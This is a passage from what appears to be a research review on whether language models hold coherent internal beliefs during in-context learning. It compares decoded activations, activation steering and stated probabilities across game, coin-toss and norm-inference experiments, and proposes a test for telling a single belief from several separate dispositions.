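To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same type of linear formula on the information in the prompt, such as past actions and payoffs, instead of on the network's activity. For the opponent's strategy, the formula did almost as well as the decoder, so the objection is plausible there. For the equilibrium and for which of two types the opponent belonged to, it did no better than chance, while the decoder did much better. This suggests that the network had already done part of the inference. They ran this control only for Llama 3.1 70B in the two-action games. The control also doesn't rule out that the network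 provides many general-purpose combinations of its inputs, from which a decoder can assemble an answer that the model never uses.

The objection would be especially serious in the shared house, because the reference learner's log-odds depend only on a weighted sum of the number of complaints of each type. A linear decoder could compute them perfectly from a network that only counted complaints. An accurate decoded posterior would therefore be no evidence that the model had inferred a norm.

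Testing whether the model uses the decoded belief is more informative. When Sobotka and colleagues shifted the network's activity toward a different belief about the opponent's strategy, the model's play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In about 95% of the two-action games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. The models also played worse than they could have by acting on their stated beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar gap in their flight recommender, which encoded more about users than its choices reflected.

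### One belief or several dispositions?

The three readings may disagree because the model has a single belief and each reading measures it imperfectly. Alternatively, the model may have several partly independent dispositions: to continue a text in a certain way, to name a norm, to give a verdict, and to write a number. In that case, there would be no single posterior for the readings to measure.

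Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence that a single belief underlies a model's different answers. In each of three areas, they asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases. The areas were screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked for a probability in some form, and 13 asked for a decision. They assumed that all 16 answers about a case depended on one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

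For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weak models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful as all the other answers combined.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives further support. In its model, examples in the prompt add evidence, changes to internal activity shift the prior, and the two add together in log-odds. Predictions from this sum correlated at 0.98 with the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B in conditions held out from the fit. But the changes to internal activity in that experiment stayed in place throughout. The formula doesn't fit the short-lived changes in *Same Answer, Different Future*, which new tosses erased.

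High predictability across cases doesn't settle whether the answers come from one disposition or several. Some patients clearly need a kidney test and others clearly don't, so even separate dispositions would mostly agree about them if each were reasonably accurate. All 16 answers were also replies to questions, so the test left out plain continuations, which diverged in Llama 3.1 8B. The test also held the evidence fixed, so it couldn't detect two dispositions that agree now but respond differently to new evidence.

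The coin results for Llama 3.1 8B are the strongest evidence for separate dispositions. If the continuation and the estimate reflected a single belief, a record that moved the continuation should also have moved the estimate, since a stated rate shows that the estimate can move. An imperfect instrument can exaggerate or understate a belief, but that doesn't explain why a record moves only the continuation and a stated rate moves only the estimate. A single-belief explanation would also need each instrument to work differently for each form of evidence, and the single belief would then explain little. Similarly, Li, Chen and colleagues' small models shifted their predictions toward a richer rule without choosing to pay for it.

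This case is weaker for larger models and for models that reason before answering. In larger models, the estimate came to follow records as well as statements, and when models wrote out the counts, they gave records and summaries almost the same weight. A single belief is therefore a reasonable working assumption for the strongest models, at least when they reason first. It is a poor assumption for small open models that answer immediately, which are the models on which experimenters can most easily take all three readings.

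The shared house could provide a sharper test. The experimenter first uses control prompts with stated probabilities to set one correction for each reading, then gives the model many sets of complaints, some as lists and some as fair summaries. If the three corrected readings agree on the posterior for each set, and still agree after one more complaint, that suggests they reflect a single belief. The evidence would be stronger if changing the network's internal activity moved all three readings together.

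Separate dispositions would produce crossed effects. For example, a list might move the token probabilities toward N2 without changing the stated confidence, while the summary changed the stated confidence but not the token probabilities. It would also be evidence against a single belief if the readings agreed before the extra complaint but moved by different amounts after it, provided the corrections still worked on new control prompts. A constant difference between two readings wouldn't favor either interpretation, since a biased instrument or a separate disposition could produce it.
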